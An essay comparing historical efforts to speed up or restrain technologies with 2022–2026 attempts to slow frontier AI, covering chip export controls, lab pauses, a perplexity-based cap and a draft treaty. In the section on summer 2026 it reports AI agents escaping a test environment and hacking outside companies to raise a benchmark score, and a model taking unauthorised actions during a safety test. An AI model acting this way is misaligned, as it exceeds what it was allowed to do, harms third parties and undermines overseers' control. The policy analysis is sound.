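In 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like the ones that split the atom and reached the moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in five years. Some campaigners had spoken of a cure by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary.

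The US cancer programme launched in 1971 did not produce a general cure, because scientists did not understand the disease well enough. Cancer is many diseases, and nobody had yet identified the human genes that drive them. The National Cancer Institute spent heavily on looking for viruses that caused common human cancers, but viruses do not cause most cancers. Doctors did make great progress against a few kinds, including childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer.

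The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Much of the fall came from people smoking less, which did not require a discovery. The programme's research also led to better drugs, and some of the work on viruses later helped scientists identify HIV. It looked like a failure in 1976 and a much better investment forty years later, though nobody knows how much of the progress would have happened without the programme.

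### What separates the failures from the successes

Four common explanations for failure are that scientists lacked the knowledge, nobody wanted to buy the product, nobody could measure progress, and political supporters protected a bad project. The table applies the first three to these cases.

| Programme | Did anyone know how to do it? | Was there a buyer? | Could outsiders measure success? |
|---|---|---|---|
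| Manhattan Project | In principle | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic fuels | Yes | Only if oil was expensive | Yes |
| Fifth Generation | No | No | Hardly |
| Strategic Computing | No | Partly, the armed forces | Speed, but not intelligence |
| Breeder reactors | Yes, but not reliably | Only if uranium was scarce | Yes |
| War on cancer | No | Yes | Yes |

The cancer and AI programmes disappointed because researchers did not know enough to make a working product, though one would have had plenty of users. Chemists had known how to make synthetic fuels for decades, and the main problem there was the lack of a buyer, as it was for breeder reactors once uranium proved plentiful. In both cases the government had bet on a price forecast that turned out to be wrong. The Manhattan Project did not depend on prices, because the government paying for the bomb was also its only customer. The Congressional Research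 Service makes the same point about Apollo, and adds that energy research had several conflicting goals, while Apollo and the Manhattan Project each had one.

Measurement explains less about why programmes succeeded or failed. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's target, barrels of fuel, was easy to measure, but it led the corporation to plan for production when it needed to learn. Strategic Computing's managers could measure speed but not intelligence, and they gradually came to focus on speed. A good test did help with speech recognition, where DARPA gave every team the same recordings and compared their results each year. By 1989 one system recognised a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. Such tests are most useful when passing them requires the ability people want.

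Political support explains how long a programme lasts better than whether its technology works. Breeders survived partly because they justified the plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, and those plants gave governments somewhere to send waste that no town wanted. Concorde survived because neither government could easily withdraw. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had little political support left once the oil companies lost interest, and it closed within six years. But persistence is not always a mistake, since cancer research and solar power also needed decades of support after their early promises had failed.

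Six well-known programmes are too few to give a success rate, and a different selection might lead to a different conclusion. They do suggest that a crash programme is a good bet only if scientists already understand the principle and somebody will still want the product when it is finished.

### The cost of moving scientists

Money can help fill a gap in knowledge if it persuades scientists to work on the problem. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much this costs, using cases in which the US National Institutes of Health invited applications on topics it had chosen. The paper modelled how scientists decide whether to apply, given the money on offer and the competition they expect, and found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change subject even slightly.

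According to the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), persuading a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers describes a change of that size as a small difference in subject. At that price, moving 500 scientists would cost $500 million a year. The published abstract omits the figure but still describes the costs of switching as large. It also reports that the scientists who pursued these grants may have been productive enough to more than repay the extra cost.

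These estimates describe modest moves by medical researchers in peacetime. Many physicists went to Los Alamos on ordinary salaries because they were afraid of Hitler, so a shared sense of danger can partly substitute for higher pay. A programme can also train newcomers, as the Fifth Generation project did, but training them takes years.

### The dangers that came with success

The Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear weapon and began an arms race. The physicist Niels Bohr warned Rotblat of such a race at Los Alamos before anyone had tested a bomb. American nuclear weapons programmes from 1940 to 1996 cost $5.8 trillion in 1996 prices, including future clean-up, according to Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996*. The Manhattan Project accounted for less than 0.5% of that. Historians often estimate that the bomb design stolen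 from the project saved Soviet scientists a year or two.

Breeder programmes failed commercially but still created a danger. Governments built plants to separate plutonium from spent fuel, which would provide the first fuel for breeders. India's 1974 nuclear test used the first plutonium the country had separated for its breeder programme. By 2010 the world had about 250 tonnes of separated plutonium left over from these plans. That is enough for about 31,000 bombs, based on the 8 kilograms that international inspectors treat as enough for one.

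## Comparing the two records

Single cases can support almost any view of whether people can steer technology, so a few researchers have tried to survey the whole record of technological restraint. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, compiled the longest list, an unfinished database that he drew on for a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay. In an online comment, Maas said the database had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

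Maas sorted the cases by cause, and many had nothing to do with caution. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone thought of the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other cases were deliberate. A Soviet committee rejected OGAS, a proposed national computer network, and the United States never built the physicist Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

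Some of the deliberate decisions are doubtful examples of restraint. Maas includes Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off copper needles in orbit. The needles went up in 1963 and worked, but communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. Maas also includes DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which fell short mainly because its AI software did not work. The same programme can therefore appear in one list as a failed acceleration and in another as a technology that a government gave up. Maas rated the strength of restraint in each case but called the ratings subjective. The list also omits most failed attempts at restraint, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

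AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a much stricter test. Someone must have had reason to expect a large gain from a technology and passed it up because the technology would harm others. A company that drops an unprofitable product does not qualify. By late 2023 the project had investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

Even these cases may not pass the test, because it is unclear who could have captured the gains. AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls it the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Cleaner air from nuclear power, for example, benefits the public much more than the company that builds the reactor. The size of the gains is also uncertain. AI Impacts estimates that the lack of challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines led to $1 trillion to $10 trillion in losses and 100,000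 to a million deaths. Castillo and colleagues put the pandemic's harm at about $1 trillion a month, so the top figure would require ending the pandemic ten months sooner, which no trial could have done while factories could not make enough doses.

The project's most useful finding is that regulators and ethics boards get the blame if they approve something harmful, but hardly anyone blames them for blocking something useful. This helps explain how a small committee can hold back a technology worth billions of dollars.

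### How much protest contributed

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated how much protest had raised the chance of restraint in several cases. Protest here includes demonstrations, open letters, and lobbying by campaign groups.

| Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tougher British emissions targets, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of Harvard's geoengineering test | 30 to 60 |
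| Europe's pause on genetically modified crops | 30 to 50 |
| Germany's nuclear exit | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1 to 15 |

Each figure is the chance of the outcome with protest minus the chance without it. Harrison at first assumed the outcome was certain once people protested, until a reader pointed out that this exaggerates the effect. For example, if protest raised the chance of a ban from 50% to 80%, it contributed 30 percentage points, but the original method would have given 50.

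The ranges are Harrison's personal judgements, mostly made after two to four hours of reading per case. Harrison also disclosed having taken part in AI protests. The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because in all of them the protesters got at least some of what they wanted. Christians for Impact's *Social Activism* summarises research by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, and reports that most movements achieve little while a few achieve a great deal. Harrison's figures are therefore of little use for predicting what a new movement will achieve.

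The estimate for genetically modified (GM) crops rests on the most research. For *Go Mobilize*, Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, major supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and from 1999 new approvals stopped for several years. In 2018, European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

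Campaigners had been warning about GM crops since the 1980s with little success. Opposition grew after the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved GM crops. Green parties in several governments also helped. An estimate of 30 to 50 points for protest seems reasonable, but nobody can check it, because the protests, the food scare and the hostile press coverage all happened at the same time. Europe's restraint was also partial, since it still imports large amounts of GM animal feed.

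### What treaties achieve on average

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a 2022 synthesis they carried out with colleagues. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

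To combine studies of such different subjects, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that prevents 1,000 deaths, give or take 500, gets the same score as one that prevents 10, give or take 5. The score measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how much good the treaty did. A treaty that works can also score low if researchers have little data. Most of the 53 treaties had nothing to do with holding back a technology, so the average is a poor forecast of how well a treaty to do that would work.

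Outside trade and finance, the only design choice linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This finding rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. Those two could have done better for many other reasons. Still, the history of technology bans is consistent with the finding. The Montreal Protocol had trade penalties and succeeded, while the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and the Soviet Union ignored it.

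Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better, and studies found larger effects when they measured from signing rather than ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change behaviour more than the law that follows. But, as with the nuclear treaty, governments may already have decided to change when they sign.

### The claim that useful technologies always spread

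Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that "proliferation is the default". He points to the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press of its own until 1727, and to Japan and China, which shut out foreign technology but eventually had to adopt it. He allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception, partly because they are so hard to make.

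Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* gives similar examples. In the 1810s the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines that threatened their trade. They never numbered more than a few thousand, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to stop them. Far more people gained from cheap cloth than lost their jobs to the machines. This is good evidence that a small group of workers can seldom stop a technology that benefits almost everyone else, but weaker evidence of what happens when governments themselves fear a technology.

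The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the general idea more carefully in his technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, takes the conjecture seriously but doubts some of the history behind such claims. For example, there is little evidence that the Ottomans had a comprehensive ban on printing. Some examples of successful restraint are also weak. Maas cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but historians have since found that Japanese villagers kept large numbers of guns.

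The conjecture gives no date, so no delay could disprove it. It also concerns whether anyone obtains a capability, while Suleyman's claim is about how widely a technology spreads. The evidence on discovery favours the conjecture. British intelligence kept public-key cryptography secret, but academics found it independently within four years. *Are Technologies Inevitable* notes that inventors explore only part of a vast range of possible designs, and that early leads often depend on luck. It also notes that many paths can lead to the same basic facts of nature.

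The evidence on spread counts against the strong version of the claim. CFCs were cheap, useful and in use all over the world, and governments removed nearly all of them. This is evidence against inevitability even though refrigerators survived, because the purpose of the treaty was to switch to a safer design. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely to protect dairy farmers. The ban failed in the end, but only after it had kept a simple and popular product out of the shops for about sixty years.

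*Differential technological development* points out that even if every technology arrives eventually, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. The history supports the claim that a technology will probably spread if it is cheap, easy to copy and in great demand, which is narrower than Suleyman's claim.

### Which cases people remember

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint works, because broken treaties are better remembered than weapons that nobody built. People overestimate how often acceleration works, because far more of them remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo than the failed Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Sandberg thinks that Apollo and the Manhattan Project probably each gained a decade or more, but he doesn't show how. He also calls them bad examples, because an arms race gave them a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

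An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose governments make 100 attempts to slow technologies and 100 to speed them up, and 30 of each succeed. Historians record 5 of the successful delays and 40 of the failed ones, but 25 of the successful accelerations and 10 of the failed ones. In the recorded cases, slowing appears to work 11% of the time and acceleration 71%, although the true rate is 30% for both.

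Mistakes about motive instead raise the apparent success rate for slowing. If historians also count ten hopeless projects as successful restraint, the rate rises from 11% to 27%. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so it is impossible to correct for them.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the best available answers to the five questions about tractability. The last column is a judgement about how likely it is that the policy caused the change.

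| Policy | Years lost or gained | Territory | How long it lasted | Cost | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowing** | | | | | |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Perhaps 10 for programmes that succeeded; most later ones never did | World, except nine states | Since about 1970 | Never totalled | Medium |
| Biological weapons treaty | None in the Soviet Union | Member states | Since the 1970s | Low | Low |
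| CFC phase-out | Ended nearly all production | World | Over 30 years, with one large breach | Dearer chemicals; some substitutes warm the climate | High, together with the science |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Half a year; one or two years for some teams | World | Months, then rules that loosened | Small | High |
| US stem cell funding limits | Nearly 3 years of American output, 1 of the world's at most | United States | About 2001 to 2007 | Lost and displaced research | Fairly high |
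| Human cloning bans | Little before 2018; unknown since | Dozens of countries | Since the late 1990s | Low | Low |
| Opposition to geoengineering tests | Several | Mostly Western universities | Continuing | Unknown | Fairly high for tests, low for use |
| Supersonic flight ban | 0 to 20 for a quiet airliner | United States | Since 1973 | Unknown | Low |
| Nuclear power restrictions | Decades in some countries | Germany, Italy, the United States and others | Now easing in several countries | About 1,100 deaths a year in Germany, by one estimate | High in Germany, medium in the United States |
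| Encryption export controls | About 5 for ordinary users | Outside the United States | Until 2000 | Security flaws until 2015 | High |
| **Accelerating** | | | | | |
| Operation Warp Speed | Months for Moderna; little for the first dose | Rich countries first | Permanent | $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 | Medium |
| Pneumococcal purchase guarantee | Probably under 5 | Poor countries | Lasting so far | $1.5 billion | Low |
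| Solar subsidies | At most 11 for $1 panels | World | Lasting so far | Perhaps €200 billion in Germany, including future payments | Medium |
| AES contest | Unknown | World | Since 2001 | $127 million | High for the shared standard, low for timing |
| Manhattan Project | Unknown | United States, then its rivals | Permanent | $2.2 billion, then an arms race | High for the 1945 date |
| Synthetic fuels | None | United States | 6 years | Far less than the $88 billion planned | No gain to explain |
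| Fifth Generation computers | None towards thinking machines | Japan | 10 years | ¥54 billion | No gain to explain |

Deliberate efforts to slow or accelerate a technology usually changed its timing by between a few months and about a decade, in cases where the change can be estimated with some confidence. The causes of the longest delays are the least certain, because cost or lack of demand also held those technologies back.

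### What the successful cases have in common

Restrictions worked better where governments could control something scarce. Governments could watch enrichment plants and CFC factories, but they could not stop people from copying PGP. The chokepoint can also lie outside the technology itself. Sandberg describes a 2006 American law that stopped banks and card companies from handling payments to gambling websites. Some gamblers got round the law, but it kept the American market from growing.

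When a good substitute exists, people give up less by holding back a technology, so restraint is easier to keep up. Substitutes helped restrain the use of CFCs, and they helped with cloning too, because scientists found another source of matched stem cells. A partial substitute can be enough. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one in battle, but armies could still develop lasers that dazzle instead.

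The number of people who can act independently affects slowing and acceleration in opposite ways. Suppose each of several laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is safe. With n laboratories deciding independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.95^n

If each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of starting a harmful project, the chance that at least one starts it is 23% for five laboratories, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same effect helps when a project is good, because one willing funder is enough to start it. Solar power benefited this way when Japan and Germany kept the industry growing after American support shrank.

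GM crops show that restraint can work even when companies stand to gain a lot, although the AI Impacts cases might suggest otherwise. *Go Mobilize* reports that world sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and a few powerful companies dominated the market. But shoppers gained little from the crops, so most voters lost almost nothing by rejecting them. Who among the public benefits from a technology may matter as much as whether a company can make money from it.

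Strict limits often followed visible harm, as with the ozone hole and the Fukushima accident. AI Impacts is unsure how much such events cause opposition and how much they just give existing opponents a better argument. A disaster is not always necessary, since Europe rejected GM crops without one. Limits that follow a disaster can also cause more deaths than they prevent, as Germany's closure of working reactors did.

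Bans also differ in how much cheating it takes to defeat them. Sandberg concludes that none of the bans in the survey was watertight. Illegal production of CFC-11 slowed the ozone layer's recovery but did not cancel the benefit of everyone else's cuts. Each additional country with nuclear weapons makes the world more dangerous, but most countries still have none. By contrast, one copy of an encryption program on the internet can supply everyone. One escaped mirror bacterium could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a ban on mirror life could be useless even if 99% of people obeyed it.

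### Why a success rate would mislead

Success rates don't measure the size of each effect, so a six-month pause and the end of CFC production would each count as one success. Suppose one policy has an 80% chance of changing a technology's timing by one year, and another has a 20% chance of changing it by ten years. The first succeeds four times as often, but the second changes the timing by more on average, 2 years compared with 0.8.

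Delay and acceleration also fail in different ways. A vaccine only has to be invented once, but a ban has to hold every year. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has only a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. Such bans would still last about fifty years on average, so one that eventually collapses may have achieved most of what its supporters wanted.

The verdict can also depend on when it is made, as it did for cancer research. Ritchie and Roser point out in *International Environmental Treaties Data Introduction* that the Montreal Protocol's original limits were too weak, so a reviewer in 1988 might have called it a failure.

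Governments tend to restrict technologies that already frighten people, and donors chose a pneumococcal vaccine that was nearly finished. A high success rate for acceleration could mean only that governments and donors picked easy projects. Some policies also belong in both records. The CFC treaty, for example, held back one group of chemicals by speeding up another.

Even a fair count of successes would not show who bears the losses from failures. Taxpayers bear most of the cost of a failed crash programme, and that cost appears in a budget. An unnecessary delay harms people who go without the technology, such as those who breathe the smoke from a coal plant that a reactor could have replaced, and few of them ever know that the delay harmed them.

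## Attempts to slow AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of new technology, published an open letter to all AI labs. It asked them to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, which more than 30,000 people signed, called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Few of the signatories ran a leading lab, and the companies paid for their own training. By contrast, Paul Berg's 1974 letter on recombinant DNA came from the scientists doing the experiments, most of which were paid for by one agency.

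AI progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many tests, and finds that the score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch links this roughly to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A six-month pause would have ended well before then, so it is unclear whether it would have changed much.

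### Export controls on chips

American export controls are more likely to have slowed AI, at least in China. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines used to make them. The supply of these chips can be restricted because it depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

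US export controls on AI chips had gaps from the start. Nvidia designed a chip called the H800 to fall just within the first limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The US government banned H800 sales in October 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. American policy also shifted in 2025, when officials blocked sales of a weaker chip, the H20, then allowed them again. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200.

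*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The controls can have delayed China's best models by at most that much, unless China would have taken the lead without them. The actual delay is probably shorter, since American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

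The gap is surprisingly short given how many more chips the United States has. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China 15%. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months. At that rate, Chinese labs with a fifth of the compute would be about 19 months behind if nothing else differed. They may have made up the difference by concentrating their chips on a few models, or by training on the output of American ones (distillation). The controls may also do more to limit how many people and companies in China can use AI than to limit how good China's best model is.

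Local opposition has blocked or delayed some American data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. A company that loses one site can often build at another, and nobody has worked out how much the opposition has delayed any AI model.

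### The summer of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a worldwide mechanism for a coordinated pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

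On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to pause later rather than an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

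By then, the US government had itself delayed several models. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders kept the models from customers, but a lab can keep training and using a model it is not allowed to sell.

In August, OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some of OpenAI's training. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. One of the incidents that led to its decision was Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

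Both companies used the time to add controls. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and stop the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step, but that labs needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

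The pauses did not stop new model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards.

The American government has resisted slowing AI. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord as an instruction to the companies to press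 ahead and police themselves. Within days, Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

### A limit based on perplexity

An agreement to slow down needs a measure of how far each lab has got. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one that labs already use. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The model gives each possible next token a probability. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of N tokens:

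log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

A lower score, which engineers also call a lower pretraining loss, means better predictions. OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%, but he does not know what they will be.

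He proposed that labs agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Labs would not cross a limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools now used to read a model's written reasoning. He did not say where the first limit should be.

Different labs' scores are hard to compare because each lab splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln(p_i) is 1,200 for both. If one lab divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their models score 0.92 and 0.75, and the second seems far more advanced. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI employees quickly replied that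 the adjustment was easy. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for the difference.

Labs also test their models on different texts. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he said only the shapes of the two labs' curves could be compared, because each lab uses its own data and units. Pachocki had already conceded that comparison was difficult. A shared test could solve this, but its text would have to stay secret, or labs might train on it.

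A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't capture what models gain from training after pretraining. Labs then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

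Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates this gap from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, general ability grew 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because labs under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

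Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but said that a complete system would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, was more hostile. He argued that a lab could worsen its score on purpose while barely hurting the abilities it cared about, and that research would continue under the cap, so a lab that later abandoned the cap could leap ahead.

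### How much delay there has been

Anthropic has since announced another delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

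Anthropic's pause is short by historical standards, and it may set the company back by less than its length. In Gan's model, where computing power keeps growing during a pause, a lab that stopped all its research for six weeks at the start would reach the final milestone only about two weeks late, and Anthropic stopped only pretraining. The pause may still be useful, because better security would make it harder for a less careful developer to steal the model.

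*Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI has also described pausing the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This may be the August pause with a different date, or a second pause. Either way, the known pauses total weeks at two companies, and nobody has shown that they delayed frontier AI development as a whole.

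Everything else is still a proposal. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggested a moving cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but did not explain how to enforce it. Amodei wants legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his principles include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and outside evaluators who work inside each lab with much the same access as employees. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

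### How AI compares with earlier cases

Unlike encryption software, AI chips are scarce, which gives governments something to control. But the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given ability keeps falling, whereas a nuclear bomb takes about as much uranium now as it did in 1970. If the compute needed for an ability halves every eight months, a limit on chips has to become eight times stricter every two years to keep that ability out of reach.

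Only a few companies can train the most capable models, which makes an agreement to slow down easier to reach and reduces the chance that one of them wrongly decides a dangerous project is safe. Their lead over other developers is short, though, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

The private gains from AI are much larger than those in most cases of successful restraint. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. European shoppers lost little by rejecting genetically modified crops, but many voters use AI, and many more own shares that depend on it. CFC makers could sell a substitute, while an AI lab has no equally profitable product to sell in place of a more capable model.

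A slowdown is hard to verify because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what every chip does and let auditors check the logs. In their example, a lab cuts the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable from 66% to 20%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the cut would slow the lab's research by about 45%. Nobody has yet tried the scheme on a lab that wanted to cheat. Dean and Larsen think companies under pressure to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

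### The draft treaty

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twenty times that. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth roughly half a million dollars, would have to keep it at a declared site open to monitoring.

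The two limits work together. Sixteen H100s, running at realistic efficiency, would need about five years to carry out 10^24 calculations, so someone cheating with a cluster small enough to escape the rules would make little progress. But if training methods kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the same result would need only about 1/180 of the compute after five years, and the sixteen chips could produce it in about ten days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient.

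The ban on research into better methods is the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply and cooling, but research consists of ideas and small experiments, so they would have to question scientists and read private work to find it. Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control suggests that governments would resist such inspections because they also expose military and commercial secrets. The ban would partly enforce itself, since researchers usually need large training runs to find out whether a new method works at scale.

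Critics can also object that the draft would forbid new models much smaller than ones people already use, and that governments might never agree that lifting the limits was safe. Its drafters concede that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the limits less effective. Trump's refusal to work with China on AI safety rules out, for now, the US-Chinese partnership central to the treaty.

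### What the nuclear analogy gets wrong

The draft borrows from nuclear inspection, as do many proposals for governing AI. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute is a good target for regulators because they can detect it, count it and restrict access to it, and because few companies supply it. Fissile material has the same properties. Other scholars draw lessons from nuclear diplomacy. The Baruch Plan failed while only one country had the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later succeeded when two rivals both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. By that reasoning, the United States and China might agree to keep advanced AI from other countries and terrorists before they agree to limit their own.

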